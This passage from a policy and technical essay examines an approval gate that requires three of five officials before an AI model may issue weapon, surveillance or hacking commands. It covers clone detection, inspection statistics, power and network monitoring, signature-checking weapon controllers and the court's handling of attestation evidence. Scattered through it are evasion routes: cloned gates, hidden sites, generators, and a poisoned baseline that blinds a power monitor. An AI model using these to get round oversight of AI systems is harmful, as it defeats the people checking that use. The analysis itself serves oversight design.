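Cloning the gate could let the agency use the same approvals twice. Suppose three officials approve a strike, and the gate marks their approvals as used once it releases the command. A clone has no record of that, so the agency could give it the same approvals and launch a second strike. Both gates would be genuine and require three approvals. To prevent this, each copy could create its own key when it starts, and the officials' smart cards could sign that key's hash along with the command. An approval would then work at only one gate. The key has to stay in memory, because SGX lets every clone read what another copy has saved to disk.

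The same research group built a detector called CloneBuster. Each copy of a program repeatedly fills one part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and measures how long it takes to read the data back. Copies of the same program use the same part, so they push out each other's data and the reads slow down. Briongos and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 0.99, even with a demanding program running in the background.

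CloneBuster works only within one machine. *No Forking Way* (2023), the paper that introduced it, defines clones as copies of the same program file running at the same time. A virtual machine that contains the model but no gate has different software, so CloneBuster would not find it. This research helps guard against the agency using an approval twice, but it does little about commands that need no approval.

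### What 1 percent of a data center can do

Gloria Z gives the example of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The reports suggest that approved work fills all of them, but the operator has diverted 1 percent of the capacity. The diverted part comes to

**10,000 × 0.01 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second**

At that rate, it would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which a treaty drafted by MIRI researchers would prohibit training a model. But the agency already has a model and only needs to run it. *Inference economics of language models* puts the main cost at two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight that the model uses for that token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) also shows that speed can depend on how fast a GPU reads weights from its memory, so arithmetic alone gives a ceiling.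 As an illustration, a model with 37 billion active parameters, the size of the freely available DeepSeek-V3, would have a ceiling of

**10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.35 million tokens per second**

Measured speeds are lower. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, just under 1 percent of a fleet this size. SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* give figures for DeepSeek-R1, a related model of the same size, on the H100 and the newer B300.

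| Basis | Tokens per second, one GPU | Tokens per second, 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic ceiling | 13,500 | 1,350,000 |
| H100, generating text in bulk (SGLang Team) | 2,785 | 278,500 |
| H100, highest speed measured (SemiAnalysis) | 1,376 | 137,600 |
| H100, with quick replies for each user (SemiAnalysis) | 74 | 7,420 |
| B300, with quick replies for each user (SemiAnalysis) | 1,779 | 177,900 |

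The bulk figure assumes that other machines have already processed the prompts. In the SemiAnalysis test, the model read about 8,000 tokens and wrote about 1,000 for each request. That is enough to go through some of a person's messages and write a page or two about them. Even at the lowest figure, 7,420 tokens per second, 100 GPUs could do this for about 71,000 people a day.

### The chance that random inspections find an ungated machine

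Suppose that a fraction *f* of the machines on the inventory run the model without the gate, and an inspector checks *n* machines at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a machine that is in order. The chance that at least one check finds an ungated machine is therefore

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1 percent of the machines are ungated, the chance that 100 random checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Cankaya tabulates more cases in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI.

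| Machines checked | Chance of a find if 1% are ungated | Chance of a find if 0.1% are ungated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so 300 checks work about as well on 100,000 machines as on 10,000. Random checking can therefore catch large-scale cheating with relatively few checks. It is much worse at finding a single ungated machine, which may be all the agency needs. If one machine in 10,000 is ungated, checking 300 different machines has a 3 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance would require checking 9,500.

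The formula also assumes that the agency cannot shut down an ungated virtual machine while the inspector is on the way. Above all, it applies only to machines on the inventory. An inspector drawing from the inventory will never select a server that the agency left off it, so 300 clean checks are no evidence about unlisted servers.

### Looking for unlisted machines

An overseer could start an inventory from sales records, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for. An agency can also rent GPUs, so the inventory would have to include cloud contracts.

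Physical searches work best on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data center with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s because of its unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred fit in a 12-meter container that draws about 100 kilowatts and doesn't look distinctive from outside. They conclude that as violations need less computing, finding hidden machines is the first control to fail.

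In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest combining inspections with records from the suppliers of other data center equipment, and checking known data centers for hidden rooms. They warn that inspectors would struggle to find a hidden site with strong operational security, which a security agency can be expected to have.

Electricity use is harder to hide. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. On their own meter they would stand out, because they draw power all night, when most businesses are closed. They are much harder to find behind a larger customer's meter, and about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide them. Even so, Parshall calculates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have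 a 95 percent chance of exposing a secret training run within two years. Inspectors would have to find only one of the roughly 130 such sites that the run in this example needs.

The result is much worse for an overseer looking for an ungated model that is already trained. In its baseline test, the SGLang Team ran DeepSeek-V3 on groups of 16 H100s, so one hidden site could be enough to run the model. Inspectors would need about 223,000 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding one site among 235,000. The agency could also run the model only in office hours, which would make its power use look more ordinary. Or it could use a generator, which Parshall leaves out of the analysis. Inspectors with a right to enter every building the agency owns or rents would have far fewer places to search, but they would miss a machine that a friendly contractor keeps.

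### Accounting for the machines that are known

Overseers can do more about machines they know of. To rule out a second virtual machine, the report would have to cover the hypervisor as well as the gate, and reviewers would have to confirm that the hypervisor starts nothing else. Flashbots' method of adding a TPM report on the host software would provide part of this evidence. Reserving all the server's GPUs for the gate's virtual machine would also help, because a second virtual machine would then have only the ordinary processor. In the *Attestable Audits* test, a small model running on an ordinary processor produced fewer than two tokens per second. The agency could still stop the gate at night and give the GPUs to something else, but the gate's continuous reports would then stop too, and the overseer would count that as a failure.

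Compute accounting is meant to cover a whole data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets outsiders verify it, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult even for limits on training, which takes an enormous number of chip-hours.

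A gate requires far more precise accounts. Suppose an ungated model uses 100,000 tokens to plan and carry out a break-in. At the SGLang test's speed, that takes one GPU about 36 seconds. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs has 864 million GPU-seconds in a day, so the accounts would have to be accurate to one part in 24 million to detect it. Parshall puts the accuracy of the best electricity billing meters at 0.1 percent, and an error of that size in this fleet would equal ten GPUs working all day. Compute accounting might show that the agency is not secretly processing the whole population's messages, but it could not rule out one unapproved operation.

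Power measurements on individual chips are sensitive, but researchers have mostly used them to look for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to a GPU's power cable and recorded the current while the GPU read prompts, generated text or sat idle, all of which were permitted. Software that had learned only these patterns flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

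The method depends on an untampered recording to set the alarm threshold. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of that recording made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely, without raising any false alarms that would reveal the problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports good results from a whole-building meter on simulated data, but it also treats running a model as the innocent activity. An ungated model that answers a command probably looks much like a gated one in power data.

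The timing could still reveal an ungated copy. If the gate's log shows no commands between two and four in the morning, but the electrical current shows a GPU generating text, the agency needs to explain the mismatch. To hide it, the agency would have to invent routine commands to fill the gap, and those could be checked.

### Network taps and repeated work

Cankaya proposes a system that could check such commands. It is meant for agreements between rival countries, and the hardest violation it tries to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. That is very close to the problem of an approved model running without its gate. In outline, it works like this:

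1. Simple devices on the data center's cables hash everything that goes in or out. The overseer receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. The overseer later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated group of computers inside the data center.
3. These computers repeat the declared work and check that they get exactly the same output. Other software then judges whether the use was allowed.
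4. Only a short verdict leaves the room, after computers trusted by each side have agreed on it.

For the agency's server, the software could check that each restricted command has a receipt with three card signatures. A command that bypassed the gate would still cross the cable, so the check could expose commands missing from the gate's own log. The check works only if guards and inspections prevent the operator from adding an untapped cable or a hidden radio link.

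Sampling again limits the share of violations, not their number. In one of Cankaya's examples, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day, and cryptographic proofs check about 11,000 of them. If all the checks pass, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules, which could still be more than 4 million. A single agency's gate is much easier to oversee. If staff send 1,000 commands a day, the overseer can check all of them.

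Cankaya also describes memory challenges, which test whether a machine has room for a hidden model. The overseer fills the machine's memory with random data, then requests pieces of it without warning. A server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds but takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another machine, so a slow answer suggests that something else is occupying the memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell two servers' memory apart this way.

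### Weights encrypted from the start

None of these checks apply to a copy of the weights outside the facility. Even a very large model fits on a pocket-sized drive, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A memory wipe can show that one machine is empty, but not that nobody copied the files beforehand.

The best protection is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that attest that they are running the gate. Copied files are then useless unless the agency can forge an attestation report. Encryption has to begin with the first delivery, because an agency that received unencrypted weights in a pilot project can keep using that version indefinitely, although the version will fall behind newer models.

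Encrypting one model does not affect any other. The SGLang test required no permission from DeepSeek's developer, because anyone can download the weights. A freely available model may be worse than the one behind the gate, but it only has to be good enough for the task, and a lot of surveillance work consists of reading and summarizing.

### Weapons that check the approvals themselves

An overseer who cannot find every copy of the model can still limit what the copies can do. The systems that carry out commands, such as weapons, payment networks and dispatch centers, could refuse any command that lacks a signature from an attested gate. Many US nuclear weapons have had a similar control since the 1960s, a coded lock called a permissive action link that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code.

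For an armed drone under the 3-of-5 rule, the check could work like this:

1. The drone's weapon controller generates a random number for the mission and sends it to the gate with its own serial number.
2. The gate adds both numbers to the exact wording of the command and sends it to the five officials. Those who agree sign it with their smart cards.
3. When the gate has three approvals, it signs the whole package with the key named in its attestation report.
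4. The controller checks that the overseer's verifier has recently certified that key. It then checks the three card signatures and both numbers.
5. If everything is correct, the controller unlocks the weapon once, for the target and period in the command. Otherwise the weapon stays locked.

An ungated model could write the same command word for word, but it would not have the signatures. This is true whether the model runs in a second virtual machine, in a container behind a warehouse or on a contractor's laptop, and whether or not it is a copy of the gated model.

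The controller should check the officials' signatures itself instead of relying on the gate's count. A stolen gate key would then be useless without signatures from three officials. The serial number prevents a cloned gate from using the same approvals for a second drone, and the random number prevents a second release by the same drone.

The check has to cover every route to the weapon, because the controller cannot distinguish a command composed by a person from one composed by an AI system. If a pilot's console can release the weapon without approvals, an ungated model could send commands through that console or tell the pilot what to do.

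Completeness is still a problem at the receiving end, where the overseer needs to know that every weapon has a working controller. But it is more manageable there, because armed forces already count their missiles and give them serial numbers, and a missile can't be copied the way a model can. The agency still holds the weapons and could replace a controller, so inspectors would need to seal and test the controllers. Older weapons might have no controller to upgrade, and a commercial drone with explosives attached would have none.

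Military commanders will also object that a lock can fail when they need the weapon. If an enemy jams the drone's radio, new approvals cannot reach it. For a planned strike, the officials could sign an approval before takeoff that stays valid for a few hours. That would not work for a system that has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so defensive weapons would probably need an exemption. The exemption should depend on what the weapon can physically do, not on a label in the command, because an ungated model can add the label.

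### Payments, dispatch and surveillance orders

A receiving system is a stronger safeguard if someone outside the agency runs it. Suppose the treasury pays the agency's bills and its payment system rejects any transfer above $100,000 that lacks the gate's signature. The agency cannot change that rule by altering its own servers. It could still split a large payment into many small ones, so the system would also need a limit on the daily total.

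A dispatch center could apply the same check before sending armed officers to make arrests. Someone could still give the order by telephone, but the officers would know it had not come through the usual channel and would have a reason to question it. This would restore some of the resistance that disappears when machines carry out orders.

The three kinds of command in the example statute differ a great deal in how well a receiving system can control them.

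| Restricted command | Who could check the signature | What an ungated model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Release a weapon | The weapon's controller | Choose targets and advise a human pilot |
| Open surveillance on a person inside the country | The telephone company or the keeper of a database | Analyze data the agency already has |
| Break into a computer outside the government | Nobody, since the target's owner is not asked | Carry out the whole operation over an ordinary internet connection |

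Break-ins are the worst case because the receiving system belongs to the victim. The agency's network could block unsigned connections to outside computers, but an unlisted machine would not have to use that network.

Surveillance falls in between. A telephone company can refuse to start a wiretap without the gate's signature. A database can block a search, as the NSA's did after 2009 when an identifier lacked approval. But once someone has copied the records out of the database, any model can read them without anyone's approval. A limit on bulk downloads would slow the copying but would not help with records copied before it took effect.

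Planning doesn't require a receiving system. A model could work out which commanders are likely to refuse an unlawful order, draft a list of critics to arrest, or suggest the best week to declare an emergency, and its only output would be text on a screen. Somebody would still have to carry out the plan, and locked weapons and alert dispatchers could stop the parts that go through them. But a leader could use the advice to replace the reluctant commanders just by signing an order.

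## Attestation reports as evidence in court

Suppose a journalist learns that the agency opened surveillance on her phone at 2:10 p.m. on March 3, 2027. She sues in a US federal court, alleging that fewer than three officials approved it. The agency replies that the 3-of-5 gate was in force that day and offers an attestation report from that morning as proof.

In many suits against agencies, the judge reviews only the record that the agency compiled, so the rules of evidence matter little. This section assumes that the statute behind the gate gives the plaintiff a full trial before a judge.

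The agency's proof has three parts.

| Item | Where it comes from | What it shows if it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Signed report | The server's processor | The hash of the software that the processor loaded |
| Reference value | The people who reviewed the gate | The hash of the gate they approved |
| "Pass" | The verifier's software | The two hashes match and the other checks succeeded |

The agency would probably prefer to offer only the verifier's pass result, because a judge can read it, while even a decoded printout of the signed report is mostly long strings of characters. But the pass is a conclusion that depends on which reference values the verifier used, which firmware it accepted and whether its list of revoked certificates was current. The journalist's expert cannot repeat the check without the signed report.

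### Authenticating the report

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is what the party claims. One way to do this for a machine's output, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result. The agency could explain how the processor measures software and signs the report. It could also present the test in which changing the 3 to a 1 on a test server changes the measurement.

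This standard is low enough that a report from an EPYC 7003 server might meet it, even though researchers have shown how to forge such reports. The journalist would then have to persuade the judge to give the report little weight.

Since 2017 the agency has not needed a live witness for authentication. Under Rule 902(13), a "qualified person" can certify in writing that an electronic process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies of electronic data. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

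The rule for copies could cause confusion because people usually prove that a copy is exact by comparing hashes, and an attestation report also contains a hash. The hash inside the report identifies the gate. Comparing hashes of the report file shows only that the file did not change between the verifier's archive and the courtroom, so an exact copy of a forged report would pass.

The rules do not specify who counts as a qualified person, and each obvious candidate knows only part of what matters.

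| Possible signer | What the signer knows | What the signer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's system administrator | How staff set up the server and who had access | How the processor measures and signs |
| An engineer at the chipmaker | How the processor works | What happened to this processor after the sale |
| A reviewer of the gate | Which source code produced the reference value | Whether the server loaded that gate |
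| The verifier's operator | When the nonce went out, when the report came back and which checks it passed | Whether anyone had stolen the processor's key |

The administrator is the easiest signer for the agency to find, but the administrator's certificate would be the least useful because it would repeat what others had told the signer, much as the NSA's declarations about its alert list did. One certificate from the verifier's operator and another from a reviewer would be more useful to the court.

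Even a proper certificate establishes only that the evidence is authentic. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

### Hearsay and the label on the hash

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so a machine's output is generally not hearsay.

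In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally reentering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. A federal appeals court ruled that such a marker is not hearsay if the program places it automatically, but is hearsay if a person places and labels it.

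The processor's measurement is like the automatic marker. The reference value is like the label because a reviewer is asserting that this hash belongs to the approved gate. The reviewer therefore has to testify unless the agency finds a hearsay exception, such as the one for public records. Software produces the pass by comparing the two hashes automatically, but the pass is meaningless if the reviewer's label is wrong.

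Some lawyers want to extend the hearsay rule to AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) recommends an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin observes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would treat such statements as hearsay and admit them only under the existing exceptions. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules doubts that hearsay rules fit, because their remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal could affect an official's testimony that the agency's AI monitoring "found nothing unusual", but it would probably not affect a processor's hash.

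The rules are stricter if the surveillance leads to a criminal prosecution, because the Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited how far a forensic expert can pass on an absent analyst's findings. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on those findings at all, and most seem to say no, according to research for the committee. A reviewer who approved the gate's hash with a trial in mind might therefore have to testify in person.

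### Reliability under Rule 702

An expert has to explain to the judge what a matching hash means, and Rule 702 governs that testimony. The agency must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider a method's testing, peer review, error rate and acceptance among experts in the field.

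Hashes and digital signatures do extremely well on most of these points, but their failure rate is harder to establish. The chance that two different files share a SHA-256 hash by accident is negligible, but nobody can calculate the chance that someone stole this processor's key. An expert who tells the court that the report is "99.9999 percent certain" is describing the risk of an accidental hash match while letting the judge think the figure covers the risk of a stolen key. The judge should exclude that number.

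### Draft Rule 707

An agency could avoid Rule 702 by filing the pass with a certificate and calling no expert. The committee drafted Rule 707 to close a similar gap for AI. Under the draft, machine output offered without an expert would have to meet the standards for expert testimony if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department, which would normally defend the agency in the journalist's case, cast the only vote against.

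The published draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, which most commentators thought too broad. In May 2026 the committee declined to advance it and rewrote it to cover only AI. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, had suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The wording would matter considerably for attestation.

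| Wording | Would it cover the signed report? | Would it cover the verifier's pass? |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-generated evidence" (published draft) | Possibly | Probably |
| "Computer-generated conclusions" (Roth) | Probably not | Probably |
| "Artificial intelligence" (2026 redraft) | Almost certainly not | Arguably |

The first answer is uncertain because the committee did not intend to cover simple machines. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, in the Texas Law Review, quotes a committee memo that gives electric scales and blood pressure machines as examples. A processor that hashes a file is far more complicated than a scale, but its task is almost as mechanical.

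The last answer is uncertain because the redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives set by people. A verifier that releases a decryption key after a pass makes a decision in the literal sense. A court would probably still leave it out, because it follows a fixed list of comparisons and the committee's explanatory note describes AI as making predictions or drawing inferences from data. Roth's phrase would suit attestation better than either draft, because an unexamined judgment can enter the evidence through the verifier's pass.

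If Rule 707 did apply, the pass would easily meet some of its tests. Under the explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone can reproduce the output, and a second expert with the signed report, the reference values and the public keys can do so in seconds. Judges should also consider whether independent evaluators have access to the system, and that test would be harder to meet if the agency classified the gate's source code.

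Under the redraft, an expert might satisfy the judge before trial, and the agency could then present the pass at trial with nobody to question. The committee acknowledges this weakness and suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of corporations and defense lawyers, wanted more attention to the problem. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* proposed that an October 2026 symposium examine whether parties can meaningfully test such evidence without an expert to cross-examine.

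The symposium was to inform the committee's autumn meeting, scheduled for October 15 in Boston (PolicyRisk, *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*). The project has since looked less likely to produce a rule soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The judge in the journalist's case would therefore have to rely on the existing rules.

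### Forged reports and deepfakes

The committee has also prepared a draft Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with generative AI. A party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. Only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026).

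This draft would not cover a forged attestation report, since forging one takes a stolen key, not generative AI. But the same two steps would work well for it. To demand an investigation, the journalist should have to point to something specific, such as a broken seal, a 15-minute gap in the camera footage or a processor with a known flaw, and not just say that forgery is possible. The agency should then have to show that the report is probably genuine.

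### A nonce from the judge

A judge who doubts an old report can ask for a new one. It could work like this:

1. The court clerk generates a long random number while an expert for each side watches.
2. The clerk sends it to the agency's server as the nonce, with a limit of a few seconds for the reply.
3. Each expert separately runs the usual checks on the report that comes back.

Both sides see the same evidence at the same moment, which is much better than arguing over a declaration.

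But the result proves nothing about March 3. If the trial is in October, the agency could have run a one-approval gate in March and installed the reviewed version in September. A fresh report is more useful for enforcing a court order. If the journalist wins, the judge could order the agency to keep the gate in force. The judge could then send the agency nonces at unpredictable times over the next year.

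To show that the gate was in force in March, the agency needs a report signed in March. The nonce sets the earliest time the processor could have signed the report, and an outside timestamp sets the latest. If the verifier sent its nonce at 9:00:00 and an independent log recorded the report's hash at 9:00:02, the processor signed within those two seconds. The agency must not control the log. The commercial timestamping company Surety has published hashes in the *New York Times* since 1995, which makes backdating an entry very difficult because many libraries keep copies of the newspaper.

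The surveillance began at 2:10 p.m., five hours after the morning report. A second report from 5 p.m. would give some evidence about the hours in between. AMD's processors assign an identifier to each confidential virtual machine when it starts and include it in every report until that machine stops. If both reports contain the same identifier, the same virtual machine existed at both times, so nobody shut it down at noon, ran a one-approval gate in its place and then restored it. The two reports don't rule out a change to the virtual machine's memory between those times.

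If the agency kept only the morning report, the judge should ask why. Under the federal rules for civil cases, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can presume they were unfavorable.

### The strongest honest statement

Suppose the agency kept both reports and the verifier's operator also reviewed the gate. An honest expert in that position could tell the court:

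> "At 9:00 a.m. and 5:00 p.m. on March 3, I sent the server a new random number and, within two seconds, received a signed report containing it. The signatures match the processor that inspectors registered when the agency installed the server. Both reports identify the same virtual machine, which had loaded a gate program and settings file with the hashes I had recorded. I built that program from source code I had read, and its settings require approval from three of five named officials. Unless someone had stolen the processor's key, defeated its protection or changed the software in memory, that gate was on that server, with those settings, at both times. I have no evidence that anyone did so. I do not know what other machines were doing."

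This is strong evidence, and much better than a declaration that the gate exists. It also gives the journalist's lawyer plenty to ask about.

| Subject of the question | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| Whether this surveillance request went through the gate | The reports cannot show that. A command receipt with three officials' signatures could. |
| Whether the agency ran the model on another machine | The expert does not know. |
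| Whether someone could have stolen the key | Researchers have forged reports from an older AMD generation. The expert knows of no such forgery for this one, and relies on seals and cameras to rule out tampering. |
| Whether someone could have changed the threshold at noon and changed it back | Yes, if they found a flaw that let them alter the gate's memory. |
| Whether the gate would have recognized the request as surveillance | The hash does not show that. The expert would need tests of how the gate classifies requests. |

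The first answer hurts the agency most. The agency argued that the surveillance could not have begun without three approvals, but the reports establish only that a gate requiring three approvals was available. The agency should produce a receipt for the request if it has one. Otherwise, the reports do little to answer the journalist's complaint.

### What the presumption of regularity adds

The agency will also rely on the presumption that officials do their jobs properly. In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), a case about a Guantánamo detainee, a federal appeals court applied this presumption to a government intelligence report. It presumed that the report accurately recorded what a source said, but not that the source was telling the truth. The dissenting judge objected that the court had little reason to presume even accurate recording, because the report came from a hurried and poorly understood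 process.

A court might presume that the agency's clerk filed the right attestation report. That would not establish that the processor was sound or that the reviewers had understood the gate. The presumption concerns the conduct of officials and should not extend to the software they use.

Attestation could help the journalist more than the agency. She needs evidence of a problem before a court will look behind an official's account, and a failed or missing report could supply it. An agency without attestation has no such reports to explain, so even an agency with nothing to hide has a reason not to adopt it voluntarily.

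### Secret settings and closed courtrooms

Some of the evidence will be classified. In a civil case, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash had asked for the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would endanger national security, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it contained very little about the secret equipment on board.

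If the privilege succeeds, neither side can use the evidence. But courts have also dismissed lawsuits because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The agency might therefore still rely on a secret gate, by arguing that it would win if it could show the gate's classified settings.

Attestation can weaken that argument, because much of the proof doesn't require secrets. The journalist's own expert could check the signature, the nonce and the hashes in open court. Only the settings file would need closed review. The judge could read it privately, or appoint an expert who already has a security clearance to read it and report how many approvals it requires, whether the five officials are the right ones, and whether domestic surveillance is on the list of restricted commands.

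Criminal cases have a more detailed procedure. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve a summary or an agreed statement of facts in place of a classified document. At trial, the substitute must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to present a defense. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can dismiss the charges. The journalist has no comparable leverage because the Act does not apply to civil cases.

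A statement that "the settings require three approvals" could be a fair substitute if that were the only disputed fact, but not if the defense thought the gate had misclassified the request. The defense would then need to examine the list of restricted commands and the program that applies it.

### Access to the source code

Courts have faced similar disputes over other machines. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court considered a breath-testing device used in drunk-driving cases. Experts for both sides examined its source code and found an error that could affect the result when the device took a third breath sample. The court accepted the device in general but required changes. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of DNA-analysis software to let the defense examine the source code under a confidentiality order.

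The journalist has at least as strong a case for access, because the agency's defense depends on what the gate does. Attestation would make that access more useful. An expert who examines a breath-testing device's code usually has to trust the maker or the police about which version was installed on the night of the arrest. The journalist's expert could build the gate from the code and compare its hash with the one in the March report. If the hashes matched, any flaw the expert found in the code would also have been in the gate on the server.

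### England and the Horizon cases

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act instead required proof in criminal cases that a computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, advised that it was impractical.

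The Post Office prosecuted people who ran its local branches over money that appeared to be missing, relying largely on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution about the system. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.

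In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

Attestation would probably not have prevented this. The bugs were in the approved software, so every Horizon server could have sent a valid report. Fujitsu's staff could change accounts through access the system gave them, and those changes need not have altered any measured program. A valid report might have made things worse by giving juries another technical reason to trust the system.

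The accused needed Fujitsu's records of known errors much more than proof of which version of the software was running. The journalist should likewise ask for the gate's bug reports, the reviewers' notes and every failed attestation, as well as the report that passed. The agency's expert should have to disclose known flaws without being asked.

In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry separated evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. The signed report and the pass both seem to belong in the first group. Under the presumption, a prosecutor could file a pass and leave the defense to find a fault in a server it had never seen. The American rules at least require the party with the machine to offer some evidence that it works, although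 a certificate from someone who knows little about the machine could make that requirement a formality.

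## Writing attestation into a law or an approval

The journalist can sue only after someone has put her under surveillance, but a legislature can act earlier by making attestation a condition of running the system.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes an approval to which Congress could attach that condition. Congress would name "Protected Use Cases", government functions in which AI is especially open to abuse, and ban AI from them unless a specific law allows it. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. In the 3-of-5 example, these would cover surveillance of people inside the country, but Congress would have to add break-ins and weapon releases abroad.

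The Senate confirms department heads but not every clerk, because one clerk can do only limited harm. A single AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department, so O'Keefe thinks its design matters at least as much as the choice of a department head. General rules would not be enough because Congress cannot foresee every design choice, whereas it can judge one particular system much more easily.

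To get an exception, the president would send Congress a proposal with test results and a description of the AI models, the safeguards, the permitted users and uses, the means of oversight, and the modifications the agency may make later. Congress would negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law. Congress would approve some things in advance, such as narrow AI systems and the testing of prototypes. Federal employees who willfully deployed anything Congress had not approved would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who willfully helped them.

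An ordinary law avoids the constitutional problem in *INS v. Chadha* because both houses pass it and the president signs it. Under the ban, a new system stays off if Congress deadlocks. Passing the ban is the hard part, because it takes either the signature of a president whose powers it limits or enough votes to override a veto.

### Why the law should not contain the hash

O'Keefe relies on Congress's oversight powers to keep the government within an approval, and does not discuss attestation. But an approval describes a particular system, and an attestation report is evidence about whether a machine has loaded that system. The draft clauses below show how Congress could connect an approval to attestation reports for the 3-of-5 gate. They do not come from O'Keefe or any bill.

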